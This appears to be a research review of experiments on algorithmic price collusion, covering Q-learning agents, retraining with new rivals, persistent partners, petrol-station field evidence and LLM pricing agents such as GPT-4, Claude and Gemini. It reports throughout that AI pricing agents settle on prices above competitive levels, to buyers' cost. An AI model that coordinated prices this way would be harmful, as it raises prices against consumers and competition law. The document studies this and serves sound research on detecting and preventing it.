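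12.5 ≤ 8.5 × δ/(1 − δ), which means δ ≥ 25/42, or about 0.595.

In a slump, undercutting gains only 4.5, so the monopoly price is easier to hold. If the firms' discount factor δ is below 0.595, they can still collude by lowering the boom price, which makes undercutting less attractive, but below 0.5 they cannot collude at all. At δ = 0.55, for example, they can hold a price of 3 in a slump but only about 1.70 in a boom. Prices are then countercyclical, meaning that they fall when demand rises. Above δ = 7/12, or about 0.583, the boom price is higher than the slump price.

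Ye's agents chose from 11 prices and saw the current and previous demand states and both agents' previous prices, which makes 484 states. Ye trained 1,000 pairs at each discount factor. At δ = 0.96, 79% of the pairs charged more in booms (3.13 on average) than in slumps (2.14) and earned 72% of the best collusive profit. At δ = 0.66, 60% of the pairs charged less in booms (0.77) than in slumps (1.44) and earned 33% of the best collusive profit.

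Ye concludes that the agents learn the theory's insight by trial and error. As the discount factor rises, they do move from countercyclical pricing to higher prices in booms, but they do so later than the theory predicts, as if they were much less patient. Countercyclical pricing should end at a discount factor of 0.583, yet more than half of the pairs still priced this way up to about 0.70, and most pairs charged higher prices in booms only above 0.90. In theory, firms with a discount factor of 0.66 could charge the full monopoly price in both states.

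Ye's memory experiments help separate collusion from a simple response to demand. With an impatient agent, removing the memory of past prices eliminated countercyclical pricing, and every pair ended at the competitive price, as one would expect if low boom prices depend on the threat of retaliation. Patient agents without this memory still charged more in booms. They could not have been punishing each other, so higher prices in booms are not good evidence of a collusive scheme.

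Removing the memory of past demand also meant the agents could no longer tell whether an earlier price change was a response to demand or a rival's cut, and they moved towards charging the same price in both demand states.

These policies react to demand while fixed, which the baseline policies cannot do. But the agents had met both of the experiment's demand levels about equally often in training, and each level had its own rows in the table, so a response table would behave the same way as a profit-seeker here.

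Ye also trained pairs with demand fixed at one level, and describes this comparison as similar to a firm that trains in a static market and then deploys the agent in a changing one. Ye did not move those pairs to the other demand level, but if their states held only prices, they would keep charging the same prices after a move, and any change in profit would again come only from demand. At δ = 0.96, the average price was 2.14 in permanent slumps and 3.09 in permanent booms, and the nearest grid prices are 2 and 3. A pair charging 2 would earn 89% of the best collusive profit in the slump and 64% after a move to the boom. A pair charging 3 would earn 84% in the boom and 100% after a move to the slump, where 3 happens to be the monopoly price.

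### Random costs and noisy demand

Random costs give similar results to random demand. Ballestero's *Collusion and Artificial Intelligence* trained Q-learning agents in a market where firms take turns setting prices and their costs vary at random. With moderate uncertainty, the agents settled at a steady price or in a cycle where they undercut each other step by step and then raised prices again. With more uncertainty, only price wars remained, although profits stayed above the competitive level. *How Market Volatility Shapes Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) extends the work on demand to four learning algorithms and three standard duopoly models. Its shocks follow an autoregressive process, so demand in one round depends partly on demand in earlier rounds.

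In the 2020 experiment with random demand, the agents could still see each other's prices, so they could tell a rival's price cut from weak demand. In a 2021 follow-up by the same group, unobserved demand shocks kept the agents from monitoring their rivals perfectly. Ye reports that the Q-learning agents still learned to collude.

Demand noise affects sellers differently when they first estimate how demand depends on price and then choose the price that looks best. *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing* (Wu and Zeevi, 2026) compares "informed" sellers, which include competitors' prices in their estimates, with "oblivious" sellers, which use only their own prices. Both types add small random changes to their prices to learn.

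In one example, a seller's average demand is 2.5 − p + 0.4r, where p is its own price and r is its rival's. The competitive price is about 1.56 and the joint-profit price about 2.08. Suppose each seller ignores its rival's price when estimating demand. If the two prices happened to move in perfect step, a seller would see demand fall by only 0.6 for each unit it added to its price, because its rival's price rose too. It would estimate demand as 2.5 − 0.6p and charge the joint-profit price. If the rival's price changes were unrelated to its own, it would find the correct slope of −1, and both sellers would end up at the competitive price.

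Simulated prices in such markets can settle close to either benchmark or somewhere in between, depending on chance. Wu and Zeevi prove that prices converge to the competitive level if all sellers are oblivious and experiment enough. These sellers also have a reason to experiment more, because a seller learns its own demand better when its price varies much more than its rivals' prices. Informed sellers earn more than the oblivious sellers they compete with, and prices also end at the competitive level when all sellers are informed.

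This result weakens the suggestion that firms could reliably raise prices by ignoring their rivals. It does not contradict the earlier finding for own-price Q-learning agents, because those agents used a different learning method in a market without demand noise. The sellers in this model keep learning, so the proof applies to a learning process rather than a fixed policy.

### What a test of surprise would need

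No published experiment appears to have trained pricing agents in a stable market, fixed their policies and then let demand jump or a new firm enter. Frick kept demand deterministic and ruled out entry and exit. In 2020 Calvano and colleagues left lasting, firm-specific demand and cost shocks for future work. They pointed out that a firm might then cut its price because its costs had fallen, and a rival that could not see those costs would not know whether to punish the cut.

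An informative test would have to include the changed condition in the agent's state. Ye's design is a good starting point because its agents already observe demand. An experimenter could train them at demand levels of 6 and 10 and then set demand to 8. A table would have no row for 8, but a neural network that takes demand as a numerical input could respond to it. A sensible policy should set a price between the two it learned in training, and its punishments should still make undercutting that price unprofitable. The experimenter could check both against the best possible reply.

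Agents should face the shock with their training partners in one set of trials and with strangers in another. If they faced it only with strangers, the loss from the new pairing would obscure the loss from the shock, as seems to have happened in the cost experiment. Training other agents from scratch in the new market would show what prices the same learning method reaches there, and testing untrained agents would show what prices the starting values alone produce.

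To test entry, researchers need to give the table or network an input for a third seller's price before training begins. The incumbents also need some training with a third price present, or the test will only measure the starting values attached to that input. One way would be to train them with an occasional third seller that follows a few scripted rules, then introduce an entrant that follows a rule they have not encountered. To tell the four accounts apart, the entrants should include one that never reacts to the incumbents and one that raises its price only after they have punished it. The incumbents' prices and profits must be reported separately from the entrant's, since the three-firm average can look collusive while the incumbents are losing money by not changing their prices.

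## What happens when the agents go on learning

A firm can let its agent keep updating its table after it starts setting prices in the market. The agent may then return to high prices with an unfamiliar rival, even if the policy it started with did not produce them.

### Rematching with learning left on

In 2020, Calvano and colleagues rematched their trained agents with new rivals and let all the agents keep learning. The researchers switched off random exploration, so each agent always charged the price with the highest estimated value in the current state.

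The average profit index fell from 0.85 to about 0.20, which is half of what two agents pricing at random would score. It then rose quickly, and the agents settled in less than a tenth of the time their first training had taken, though at a somewhat lower index than before. When the researchers turned exploration back on, the agents regained their original profits.

An agent that never tries a price at random can still change its price, because poor results lower the entry for the price it has been charging. Suppose an agent has learned to charge 1.78 and its entry for that price is 6.44, the value of earning 0.322 a round forever. Its new rival charges 1.58 every round, so the agent earns only 0.214. Each update lowers the entry a little. If the next-best entry in the row is 6.20 (a number chosen for illustration), the agent switches to that entry's price after 16 rounds.

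This continues until the return from some price matches its entry. The agents never try a price whose entry is too low, however profitable it might be. That would explain why the recovery was incomplete until exploration resumed.

### Is anything carried over?

The quick recovery looks like evidence that the agents kept something useful from their first training. An agent that seeks collusion should return to high prices sooner than an untrained one would. Under the definition Shah and his co-authors use, needing little further training is a sign of competence.

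But the two times are not comparable. On the standard schedule, an agent makes about 250,000 random choices during its first training, and its prices can't settle until it has made most of them. The rematched agents made no random choices, and an untrained pair with exploration switched off might settle just as quickly.

Pricing agents might learn to collude even without an earlier partner or policy. In one test, Calvano and colleagues switched exploration off and used optimistic initialisation, which starts every entry in an agent's Q-table far too high. The untrained agents learned to collude almost perfectly.

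A trained agent that meets a new rival is in a similar position. Table entries of about 6.4 correspond to a profit of 0.32 a round, but a pair with a profit index of 0.20 earns only about 0.25. The agents may therefore be carrying over entries that are too high rather than a strategy. A good control would be to give untrained agents tables with equally high entries and see whether they recover as fast as the rematched agents.

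Lopes de Moraes and De Losso argue that the old policies contribute nothing to re-learning, since fixed policies lose 80% of the price index when paired with unfamiliar rivals. That is a reasonable conclusion about the policies, but a policy records only the best price in each state. The lower entries in the agent's table determine what it tries next, and a test with learning switched off can't detect whether those entries help the agent re-learn.

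The initial fall fits the response table, as it did when the policies were fixed. The recovery is what one would expect from a learning procedure that optimizes for profit, even if the policy has no goal of its own.

### Recovery after costs change

Eschenbaum and colleagues repeated their tests while letting the agents update their policies but not explore. Against unfamiliar rivals with the same costs, collusion still broke down at first, although profits in the first 1,000 rounds were somewhat above the competitive level. Profits were high once the agents had settled again.

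The same happened when the new rival had different costs. After re-learning, each firm's profit index was between 0.65 and 0.88, close to the range of 0.70 to 0.87 in the original training. With fixed policies, the low-cost firm had done much better than its rival, and some firms had earned slightly less than the competitive profit. Re-learning removed most of that imbalance, so the agents had found a new arrangement that was profitable for both firms.

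In an earlier workshop version of the study, Eschenbaum and colleagues found that further updating, with or without exploration, restored collusion only in the agents' current environment. It did not prepare them for the next change, even after they had learned in several environments one after another.

An agent that had learned a general method for reaching high prices should get better with practice. A response table cannot store such a method. What the agent learns about a new rival overwrites what it learned about the last one, because both are stored in the same rows. The laser-tag agents that coped better with unfamiliar opponents had trained against a mixture of opponents, rather than meeting them one at a time and forgetting each in turn.

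Researchers disagree about whether re-learning is fast. Calvano and colleagues call the recovery rapid because they compare it with the first training. Eschenbaum and colleagues think it still takes too long to be feasible in a real market. Both can be right, because the first training takes so long that even a tenth of that time can be too long for a real market.

### One partner or many

Agents in the rematching experiments change rivals once, but an agent on an online platform might change rivals all the time. *Persistent Partners Raise Prices Among Learning Agents* reports a randomised experiment on the effect of such frequent changes. The researchers registered their hypotheses and analysis in September 2026, before starting the runs that would test them. All the agents start untrained, so the experiment compares two kinds of training and does not test re-learning directly.

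Four agents compete in 16 simultaneous two-seller markets. In the first condition, each agent keeps the same partner throughout, so A and B meet in eight markets, and C and D meet in the other eight. In the second condition, the computer randomly re-pairs the agents about every 50 rounds. Training lasts 8,000 rounds. Demand is the same as in the baseline market, but the agents choose from 33 prices.

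Each agent uses a small Q-table that sorts prices into four bands. An agent that can see its rival's last price has 16 main states, one for each combination of its own band and its rival's. In half of the runs, the agents can't see their rivals' prices and have only four main states. Each table is paired with a small language model, which has too little weight to overrule the table's top-ranked price. In half of the runs, the agents can send each other messages. The messages made no clear difference to prices. In the one run the researchers checked, the agents sent the same sentence regardless of market conditions.

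Every 1,000 rounds, the researchers fixed the policies, let pairs of agents play until their prices settled and recorded the profit index. Averaged over training, the index was 0.27 higher for agents that kept one partner (95% interval 0.20 to 0.35). The difference was positive in all 20 pairs of runs. A plain Q-learning agent without the language model gave the same result in 25 further sets of runs.

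The gap developed differently depending on the condition. Only the overall difference of 0.27 was a registered result, and the breakdown below came afterwards. The last column gives ranges because it comes from two sets of longer runs without messages.

| Can agents see rivals' prices? | One partner | Changing partners | Gap over training | Gap at round 8,000 | Gap at round 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
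| Yes | 0.69 | 0.43 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.08 to 0.22 |
| No | 0.53 | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.52 | 0.59 to 0.77 |

Where agents could see prices, the interval for the gap at round 8,000 ran from −0.13 to 0.46, so the gap may have been zero by then. Keeping one partner seems mostly to have made prices rise sooner. After a million rounds, agents with changing partners had also reached a profit index of roughly 0.7 to 0.8. Learning agents can therefore come to collude with several rivals in rotation, at least within a closed group of four.

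When agents could not see prices, changing partners eventually brought their profits down to about the competitive level, while agents with one partner kept theirs high. Punishment can't explain those high profits, because an agent can't respond to a price cut it can't see. Most of the high prices were also not economically stable, because from 80% of the starting points an agent with one partner could have gained immediately by cutting its price, and the partner would not have reacted.

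The number of partners seems to matter more than how long a pairing lasts. With only two agents, random pairing always matched the same two, and the difference disappeared. In an unplanned variant, each agent had about three permanent partners, and profits were about as low as with constant rematching. That comparison is based on five sets of runs.

### Testing those agents against strangers

After training, the researchers fixed the policies of the agents that had kept one partner and swapped their rivals, so that A met C and B met D. The profit index fell by 0.18 on average (interval 0.08 to 0.28). It fell by 0.33 where agents could see prices and by only 0.02 where they could not. The larger drop fits the response table, and the smaller one fits the high-price habit, as did the own-price agents that Eschenbaum and his co-authors tested.

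To test whether the agents had adapted to one particular partner or do badly with any new one, the researchers matched plain Q-learning agents that could see prices with agents from separate runs. Agents that had kept one partner lost 0.28, and those that had changed partners throughout still lost 0.18. The difference is −0.10, with an interval from −0.26 to 0.07 (negative means a greater loss for agents with one partner), so the true difference may be zero. If the point estimates are right, almost two thirds of the 0.28 loss is unrelated to having kept one partner.

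The agents with one partner also had higher profits before they met a stranger. In five earlier sets of runs with the same learner, the final profit index was about 0.77 with one partner and 0.31 with changing partners. If the later runs were similar, agents with one partner would still have scored almost 0.5 against a stranger, and agents with changing partners a little over 0.1. Training with several rivals therefore led to lower prices even before the agents met a stranger, and did not produce a policy that does well against one.

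The policies in this stranger test had trained for only 8,000 rounds. Agents that change partners for a million rounds end up colluding with everyone in their group, so it would be more interesting to test whether they also collude with an outsider. If they did, it would be the best evidence so far that a collusive policy can carry over to new rivals.

### How two agents' estimates can rise together

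Prices rose even where no agent could punish another, so the researchers looked for a mechanism that doesn't need punishment. They suggest what Banchio and Mantegazza (2022) call spontaneous coupling in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*. Two agents that keep meeting learn from the same rounds, and both earn well when prices are high and badly when prices are low. Their estimates of what each price is worth therefore tend to move together, although neither agent is reacting to the other.

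A market with two prices, Low (1.473) and High (1.925), shows how this could keep prices up. Suppose the agents have no memory and count only the current round's profit. The baseline demand formula gives these profits:

| | Rival charges High | Rival charges Low |
|---|---|---|
| Agent charges High | 0.337 | 0.118 |
| Agent charges Low | 0.368 | 0.223 |

Low earns more whatever the rival charges, so two agents with accurate information about the market would both charge it. Suppose both agents start with an entry of 0.30 for Low and 0.28 for High.

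1. Both charge Low and earn 0.223, less than they expected. After two rounds, both entries for Low have fallen to about 0.279, just below the entry for High.
2. Both switch to High in the same round. They earn 0.337, their entries for High rise, and they stay there.
3. Occasionally one agent tries Low at random while its rival charges High. It earns 0.368, so its entry for Low rises. After seven such trials, the entry is about 0.339, and the agent now prefers Low.
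4. Its rival, still at High, earns 0.118. After two rounds of this, the rival's entry for High has fallen below its entry for Low, and it switches to Low as well.
5. Both now earn 0.223. After a single round, both agents' entries for Low have fallen below their entries for High, and both return to High.

In the last two steps, each agent only followed the highest entry in its own table, though the result looks like punishment followed by forgiveness. The two returned together because both had earned less than their estimates in the same round.

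Changing partners would disrupt this. An agent that returns to High after a bad round is likely to meet a rival with a different history that still charges Low. The agent then earns 0.118 and learns that charging High isn't worthwhile. This seems to have happened to agents that changed partners and could not see prices.

*Persistent Partners Raise Prices Among Learning Agents* tests this explanation with predictions recorded in advance. One test used a learner that, after every round, works out what each of its prices would have earned against the rival's actual price and updates all its estimates. It therefore learns every round that Low beats High, so its estimates should not couple, and keeping one partner should make no difference. The difference did disappear, and even became slightly negative. But the researchers had also predicted that the learner's profits would fall near the competitive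 level, and they did not.

Coupled agents should also end up with similar tables. Where agents could not see prices, partners' tables became more alike than those of agents that were not partners. In the later runs with plain Q-learning agents, however, the tables of agents that had never met were about half as similar as those of partners. Seven of the 15 predictions held in direction, one held in part, four failed, and the researchers could not score the other three. They describe their evidence as consistent with coupling but not as proof of it.

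A simpler explanation may be that an agent with several partners learns the best response to their average behaviour, which is more competitive than the behaviour of one settled partner. Most of the test results fit this explanation about as well.

Coupling could also explain the recovery that Calvano and his co-authors saw after rematching. Both agents in a new pair start with table entries that are too high, and the same low prices earn them both less than those entries predict at the same time. They might then reach high prices together without carrying over any strategy, though nobody has compared the tables of rematched agents to check.

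### From rounds to years

Eschenbaum and colleagues found that their agents always needed more than a million rounds to finish training, and more than two million on average. How long that takes depends on how often a firm changes its prices. A round can't be very short, because a firm can't measure the profit from a new price until buyers have responded to it.

The table converts several training times. The 40,000 rounds for re-learning are the period over which Calvano and his co-authors plotted their rematched agents' recovery. The two faster methods come from Frick.

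| Process | Rounds | One round every 5 minutes | One round every hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| First training, Q-learning | 1,000,000 | 9.5 years | 114 years |
| Re-learning with a new rival | 40,000 | 4.6 months | 4.6 years |
| First training, soft actor-critic | 50,000 | 6 months | 5.7 years |
| First training, PPO | 5,000 | 17 days | 7 months |

Prices begin to rise long before training ends. Calvano and colleagues compared their agents' profits with what the agents would have earned by charging the competitive price whenever they weren't exploring. The agents beat this benchmark early on, though only modestly at first. The researchers also note that traders in financial markets might complete millions of rounds in days or even hours, but the paper's model of demand does not describe such markets.

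Exploration can reduce an agent's profit. On the baseline price grid, an agent that picks prices at random against a rival that charges the competitive price earns about 0.177 a round instead of 0.223, or about a fifth less. The 250,000 random choices in the standard schedule add up to more than 28 years of random pricing if firms set prices hourly. The loss disappears if both firms explore, because the baseline grid contains almost no prices below the competitive level.

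How much profit firms lose to exploration depends on the price grid. In the most expensive market that Eschenbaum and colleagues studied, two firms that set prices at random earn far less than the competitive profit. Even a firm that has stopped exploring and plays its best response to a random rival earns 15% less than that benchmark. A firm in that market would therefore lose profit from its competitor's exploration as well as its own.

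Re-learning without exploration is much cheaper. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso rightly point out that firms pay for it in the market, at real prices. The rematched agents that Calvano and his co-authors studied lost some of the gain from collusion for a while, but even at the lowest point recorded, they earned slightly more on average than the competitive profit. A firm would have little reason to switch its agent off during that time unless it was doing worse than average.

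### Faster learners

The soft actor-critic agents that Frick tested learn faster than Q-learning agents because their neural networks generalize from one price to nearby prices. The agents also explore more where they are less certain, instead of at the same rate everywhere. These two differences shortened training from about a million rounds to about 50,000.

The method also avoids the baseline's discounting of future profit, because Frick's agents maximise their average profit over time. If an agent discounts profit by 5% a round and prices hourly, profit a day away is worth only 29% of profit now, which is a steeper discount than most firms would apply.

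It is less clear that this quick learning was collusion, since the agents' profits ended below the level for random pricing. Frick counts an agent as having learned a punishment if a one-round price cut would not pay. About 41% of his tests met this standard after 10,000 rounds, when prices were still close to competitive. The share was 29% after 30,000 rounds and 36% after 50,000. It was no higher after prices had risen, so it is hard to attribute the rise to punishment. When a cut did pay, though, the gain was usually tiny.

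The PPO agents, which were even faster, learned to charge high prices but not to punish rivals for undercutting them. Their speed is still a practical concern, because buyers pay the same high price whether or not a threat of punishment supports it. But a rival that kept learning would have a strong incentive to undercut them.

Both results are about initial training. A network closely fitted to one partner might adapt quickly to another, or it might first have to unlearn a lot. Frick's experiment does not test which.

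### German petrol stations

The field evidence closest to these experiments comes from petrol stations in Germany. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) studied the spread of pricing software there in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*. According to Frick, they found that when two nearby competitors both adopted the software, average margins rose gradually by almost a third over a couple of years. Margins did not change significantly when a station adopted it alone.

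A gradual rise that needs two adopters resembles two agents learning to collude. Petrol stations also keep the same neighbours for years, which is the condition that raised prices in the experiment with persistent partners. But the timing doesn't fit the standard agents. The stations changed their prices about once an hour, which gives about 17,500 rounds in two years. After that many rounds, a baseline Q-learning agent that started untrained would still be choosing 93% of its prices at random. Even re-learning after rematching took more than 17,500 rounds to finish, and Frick's faster agents were still pricing close to the competitive level after 10,000 rounds.

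If the software did learn to collude, it must have used a quicker method or been mostly trained before the stations adopted it. Data on adoption and margins can't show which, or whether the software learned at all. Brown and MacKay have shown that fast, reactive pricing can raise prices even without collusion, so a fixed rule for responding to a neighbour's price might have had the same effect. The slow rise might also reflect people at the stations, or at the software supplier, adjusting the settings as they gained experience.

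It would be more informative to see what happens when one of two neighbouring adopters replaces its software, which would be a rematching in a real market. If margins stayed the same, the other station's software probably hadn't depended on its old rival. If margins fell and then slowly recovered, that would look much more like re-learning, especially if the other station could show that nobody had changed its software's settings in the meantime.

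## Pricing agents built on language models

A firm that can't wait years for an agent to learn by trial and error can use a large language model to set its prices instead. The model is already trained on a vast amount of text, so it can start at once. The firm writes a prompt describing the task, software adds the latest prices and profits before each decision, and the model replies with a price. Delta and Virgin Atlantic have recently adopted pricing tools based on this kind of AI, as Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) note in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*.

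### What is new to a language model

A Q-learning agent fills in its table in one market, so it is clear when an experimenter tests it in a different one. A language model has not been trained in the market where it sets prices, so in that sense every market is outside its training environment and every rival is new. The market may still not be entirely unfamiliar, because the model's training text probably included economics textbooks and perhaps papers about the same simulation.

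The model's state is everything in the prompt, including the instructions, the price history and any notes the model wrote to itself in earlier rounds. Its policy, the rule that turns this text into a price, depends on the model's weights, which are the numbers learned in training. With 15 possible prices, a baseline Q-learning agent has 225 states, while 100 rounds of two sellers' prices can take about 10²³⁵ forms. The model can therefore react to how a particular rival has behaved, even though its weights never change.

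A pricing agent built on a language model blurs the line between a fixed policy and an agent that keeps learning, because its policy is technically fixed but its behavior adapts as its history grows. To copy the rematching tests on Q-learning agents, an experimenter would let a model build up a history with one rival, then replace the rival while keeping the history. Most experiments with language models have instead started the model with a blank history against an unusual rival, which is easier but closer to training a new Q-learning agent against that rival.

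### GPT-4 in the baseline market

Fish and colleagues first checked which models could find the best price for a seller with no competitor. In a 2025 talk on the work, Fish, Shorrer and Gonczarowski reported that OpenAI's GPT-4 could do this but its predecessor, GPT-3.5, could not.

The researchers then put two GPT-4 agents in the baseline duopoly for 300 rounds. Each agent saw both sellers' prices for the last 100 rounds, its own sales and profits, and the plans and insights it had written in the previous round. The prompt included the agent's cost and an instruction to maximise long-run profit, but not the demand formula, any mention of collusion or the fact that the rival was also a computer. In some runs the researchers multiplied all prices by 3.2 or 10, in case the model reacted to particular numbers.

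The two versions of the prompt both made long-run profit the top priority. The first repeated this and warned against anything that would undermine profitability. The second suggested riskier experiments and mentioned that a seller usually sells more by pricing below its competitor. Over 21 runs with each version, prices and profits ended above the competitive level. The first version led to clearly higher prices than the second, sometimes above the monopoly price, and to profits close to the monopoly level.

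The second prompt gave the agents no new information, since agents given the first prompt consistently answered yes when the researchers asked whether undercutting usually sells more. A seller that had worked out the most profitable policy would have settled on the same price with either prompt, because the market and the goal were the same. How a model pursues profit evidently depends on its prompt as well as its weights.

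The agents' notes give some idea of why prices stayed high. Only 239 of the 88,419 sentences in their plans mention a price war, but an automatic measure of meaning classed 221 of those as being about avoiding one. To test whether such notes affect prices, Fish and colleagues went back to early rounds of finished runs, replaced an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding price wars, erased its insights and asked for a new price. Prices rose by 0.039 on average, about 9% of the gap between the competitive and monopoly prices. Sentences about undercutting lowered prices by 0.038. The researchers erased the insights in both cases, so the sentences probably caused the opposite effects.

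The evidence that these agents punish each other is weaker. Fish and colleagues found that an agent's price moves with its rival's previous price, which they describe as consistent with reward and punishment. With the first prompt, an agent charges about 0.10 more when its rival's last price was 1.00 higher, or about 0.20 more if the rival's price stays higher. With the second prompt, the immediate increase is only about 0.02.

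A seller not trying to punish its rival would respond more strongly than that. Between the competitive and monopoly prices, a seller's most profitable price for a single round rises by about 0.41 for every 1.00 increase in the rival's price. *Persistent Partners Raise Prices Among Learning Agents* reports a similar problem in its own forced price-cut tests. When the rival could see the cut, a third to a half of what looked like punishment was an ordinary profitable response.

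Fish and colleagues report that their main results also hold with noisy demand, unequal demand, different pricing algorithms and the much newer GPT-5.2. A high-price habit and the two goal-like accounts could each explain the high prices, but of the four accounts, the habit best fits the agents' weak response to each other's prices.

### Sellers with different horizons and information

Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, asked whether high prices survive when the two sellers differ. They started from a model in which both firms play grim trigger but may fail to notice a price cut. A firm keeps to the high price only if its discount factor is at least

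δ̄ = (π_d − π_c) / [(π_d − π_c) + ρ × (π_c − π*)]

Here π_c is the profit when both firms charge the high price, and π* is the competitive profit. A firm that drops to the competitive price while its rival keeps the high price earns π_d, and ρ is the probability that the rival detects the cut.

In the baseline market, a firm earns a profit of 0.337 (π_c) when both firms charge the monopoly price, 0.223 (π*) when they compete, and 0.368 (π_d) when it undercuts a rival that is charging the monopoly price. If the rival always detects a cut, the lowest discount factor that sustains collusion (δ̄) is about 0.21. If the rival detects one cut in ten, δ̄ rises to about 0.73. Both firms have to meet the threshold, so a single impatient or poorly monitored firm can end the collusion.

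The experiments used an open model with 32 billion parameters, made by training a Qwen model on the output of DeepSeek-R1. The researchers set an agent's patience by stating a discount factor in its prompt, 0.95 for a patient agent and 0 for an impatient one. They ran each condition ten times and stopped a run once the two prices had stayed within 5% of each other for 100 rounds, or after 1,000 rounds. The lift is the percentage by which the average price exceeds the competitive price. The monopoly price would give a lift of 31%.

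| Pair of agents | Average price | Lift | Price index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both patient | 1.801 | 22% | 0.73 |
| One patient, one impatient | 1.619 | 10% | 0.32 |
| Both patient, one unable to see its rival's prices | 1.576 | 7% | 0.23 |
| Both impatient | 1.472 | 0% | 0 |

Keppo and colleagues conclude that differences in patience and information weaken collusion. Prices did fall, but the remaining 10% rise above the competitive level in the second row need not be collusion. Suppose the impatient seller always makes the most profitable reply to its rival's last price, and the patient seller has noticed. The patient seller then does best by charging about 1.65, because its rival will reply with about 1.55. Their average price would be 8% above the competitive level without any punishment or agreement. In the run that the researchers describe in detail, the patient agent charged 1.653 and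 the impatient one 1.602, which fits this explanation better than weakened collusion.

The result for unequal information is harder to reconcile with the model. Both agents had a discount factor of 0.95, at which the formula allows the monopoly price as long as the less informed seller detects at least 1.4% of price cuts. That seller should detect far more, because it can see its own sales, which would fall by about two thirds if its rival cut its price from 1.925 to 1.473.

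In the example run, the agent that couldn't see its rival's prices stayed at 1.60, as if out of habit. The other agent behaved as if it sought profit. It tried 1.65, got no response and moved down to 1.55, close to the most profitable reply of 1.53.

A smaller check with OpenAI's GPT-5-mini shows that the lift can be a misleading measure of collusion. Two patient agents charged 2.312 on average, a lift of 57% and well above the monopoly price. The lift fell to 36% when only one agent was patient, and to 42% when only one could see its rival's prices. Keppo and colleagues count these drops as the same weakening of collusion. But profits would rise, because the mismatched pairs priced closer to what a cartel would choose. If both sellers charged the average price, the profit index would be about 0.14 for the two patient agents, 0.96 for the pair with unequal patience and 0.83 for the pair with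 unequal information.

The impatient GPT-5-mini agents were poor at maximising immediate profit. When two of them competed, they charged 1.046, barely above cost, and at that price each would earn about a tenth of the competitive profit. Pricing at cost is the textbook result for identical products, so the model may have reproduced that result instead of calculating what to charge in this market. Telling the agents not to collude had almost the same effect, with prices between 1.03 and 1.05 in three of the four pairings.

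### More sellers and a different algorithm

Keppo and colleagues also tested markets with three, four and five patient agents. They measured every lift against 1.47, the competitive price with two sellers. The competitive price falls and the monopoly price rises as the number of sellers grows, so the table adds both benchmarks for each number of sellers, calculated from the demand formula.

| Sellers | Average price | Competitive price | Monopoly price | Reported lift | Price index |
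|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.801 | 1.473 | 1.925 | 22% | 0.73 |
| 3 | 2.000 | 1.370 | 2.000 | 36% | 1.00 |
| 4 | 1.632 | 1.331 | 2.054 | 11% | 0.42 |
| 5 | 1.514 | 1.312 | 2.097 | 3% | 0.26 |

Three sellers charged exactly the monopoly price of 2.00, although they may have picked it because it is a round number. With five sellers, prices never settled within 1,000 rounds, and the reported figure is the lowest seller's price in the last round. Even that price is 15% above the competitive level for five sellers, not 3%. The claim that additional sellers bring prices back to nearly competitive levels depends on the wrong benchmark. Additional sellers did slow the agents down, from about 195 rounds with two sellers to 542 with four.

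In another test, the language model faced a Q-learning agent that had trained with another Q-learning agent, and the two never settled into a stable pattern. The lift was 2% when the Q-learning policy was fixed and 8% when the agent kept learning. The language model tried to hold its price at about 1.59, but the fixed policy's price kept jumping around the grid. The language model then lowered its price to compete. The Q-learning agent had not trained with this rival, and its erratic prices are consistent with a policy that works as a response table, as they were when it faced unfamiliar Q-learning agents.

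Two details make the size of the effect uncertain. Because prices never settled, the researchers again used the lowest price in the final round, which is bound to be lower than the average they used for most other pairs. The Q-learning agents may also have explored very little. With the exploration setting that Keppo and colleagues give, an agent makes only about 250 random choices, compared with 250,000 on the standard schedule. Such an agent would probably respond poorly to any rival.

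This result also seems to conflict with Fish and colleagues' finding that high prices survive when the firms use different algorithms. But "different algorithms" covers many pairings, and a nearly untrained Q-learning agent is especially hard to coordinate with.

A difference in model size mattered much less. When the 32-billion-weight model faced a 14-billion-weight version, the average price was 1.775, a lift of 21%. The pair took 458 rounds to settle, more than twice as long as two large models. In the example run, the larger model kept its price fairly steady while the smaller one tried different prices and eventually followed. The larger model then priced slightly below its rival to win more sales. However, both models learned from DeepSeek-R1, so they were less different from each other than two competitors' products might be.

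### Four model families in one market

Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, tested markets with four sellers, using cheap versions of Google's Gemini, Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT and DeepSeek with reasoning turned off or set to the minimum. Lee shortened the first prompt that Fish and colleagues used and showed each agent the last 20 rounds. Lee ran every combination 20 times for 200 rounds and measured results over the last 50. With four sellers, the competitive price is 1.33 and the monopoly price is 2.05.

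| Sellers in the market | Profit index | Average price | Runs that settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 0.79 | 1.91 | 19 |
| Four Gemini | 0.72 | 2.29 | 19 |
| Four DeepSeek | 0.24 | 1.51 | 14 |
| Four GPT | −0.15 | 2.62 | 0 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 0.92 | 2.08 | 20 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 0.73 | 1.82 | 14 |
| Two Gemini, two GPT | 0.35 | 2.06 | 1 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 0.33 | 1.56 | 16 |
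| Two Claude, two GPT | −0.04 | 1.55 | 3 |
| Two GPT, two DeepSeek | −0.11 | 1.55 | 2 |
| One of each | 0.02 | 1.41 | 5 |

The choice of model affected profits more than mixing models did. The profit index averaged 0.31 across all mixed markets and 0.40 in single-model markets, a gap that could be due to chance. Mixing Gemini with Claude or DeepSeek seemed to raise profits, and mixing Claude with DeepSeek or GPT seemed to lower them, but none of these differences is reliable after correcting for the number of comparisons. The evidence is stronger that profits are lower in a market with one seller using each model than in the average single-model market.

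In most of the GPT runs, prices drifted so far above the monopoly level that many buyers left the market, so GPT's negative score does not mean that it competed. The GPT agents mainly planned to stay near their rivals' prices, so the whole market followed whichever seller had moved last. Almost every market with two or more GPT sellers failed to settle.

Final prices depended a good deal on opening prices. Gemini sellers opened at 3.00 and Claude sellers at 2.50 in all 220 cases for each model. Prices usually fell during the first 30 rounds, after which Gemini and Claude rarely changed them. When a rival newly undercut them, these two models cut their own price about half the time in the early rounds, but only about a fifth of the time later.

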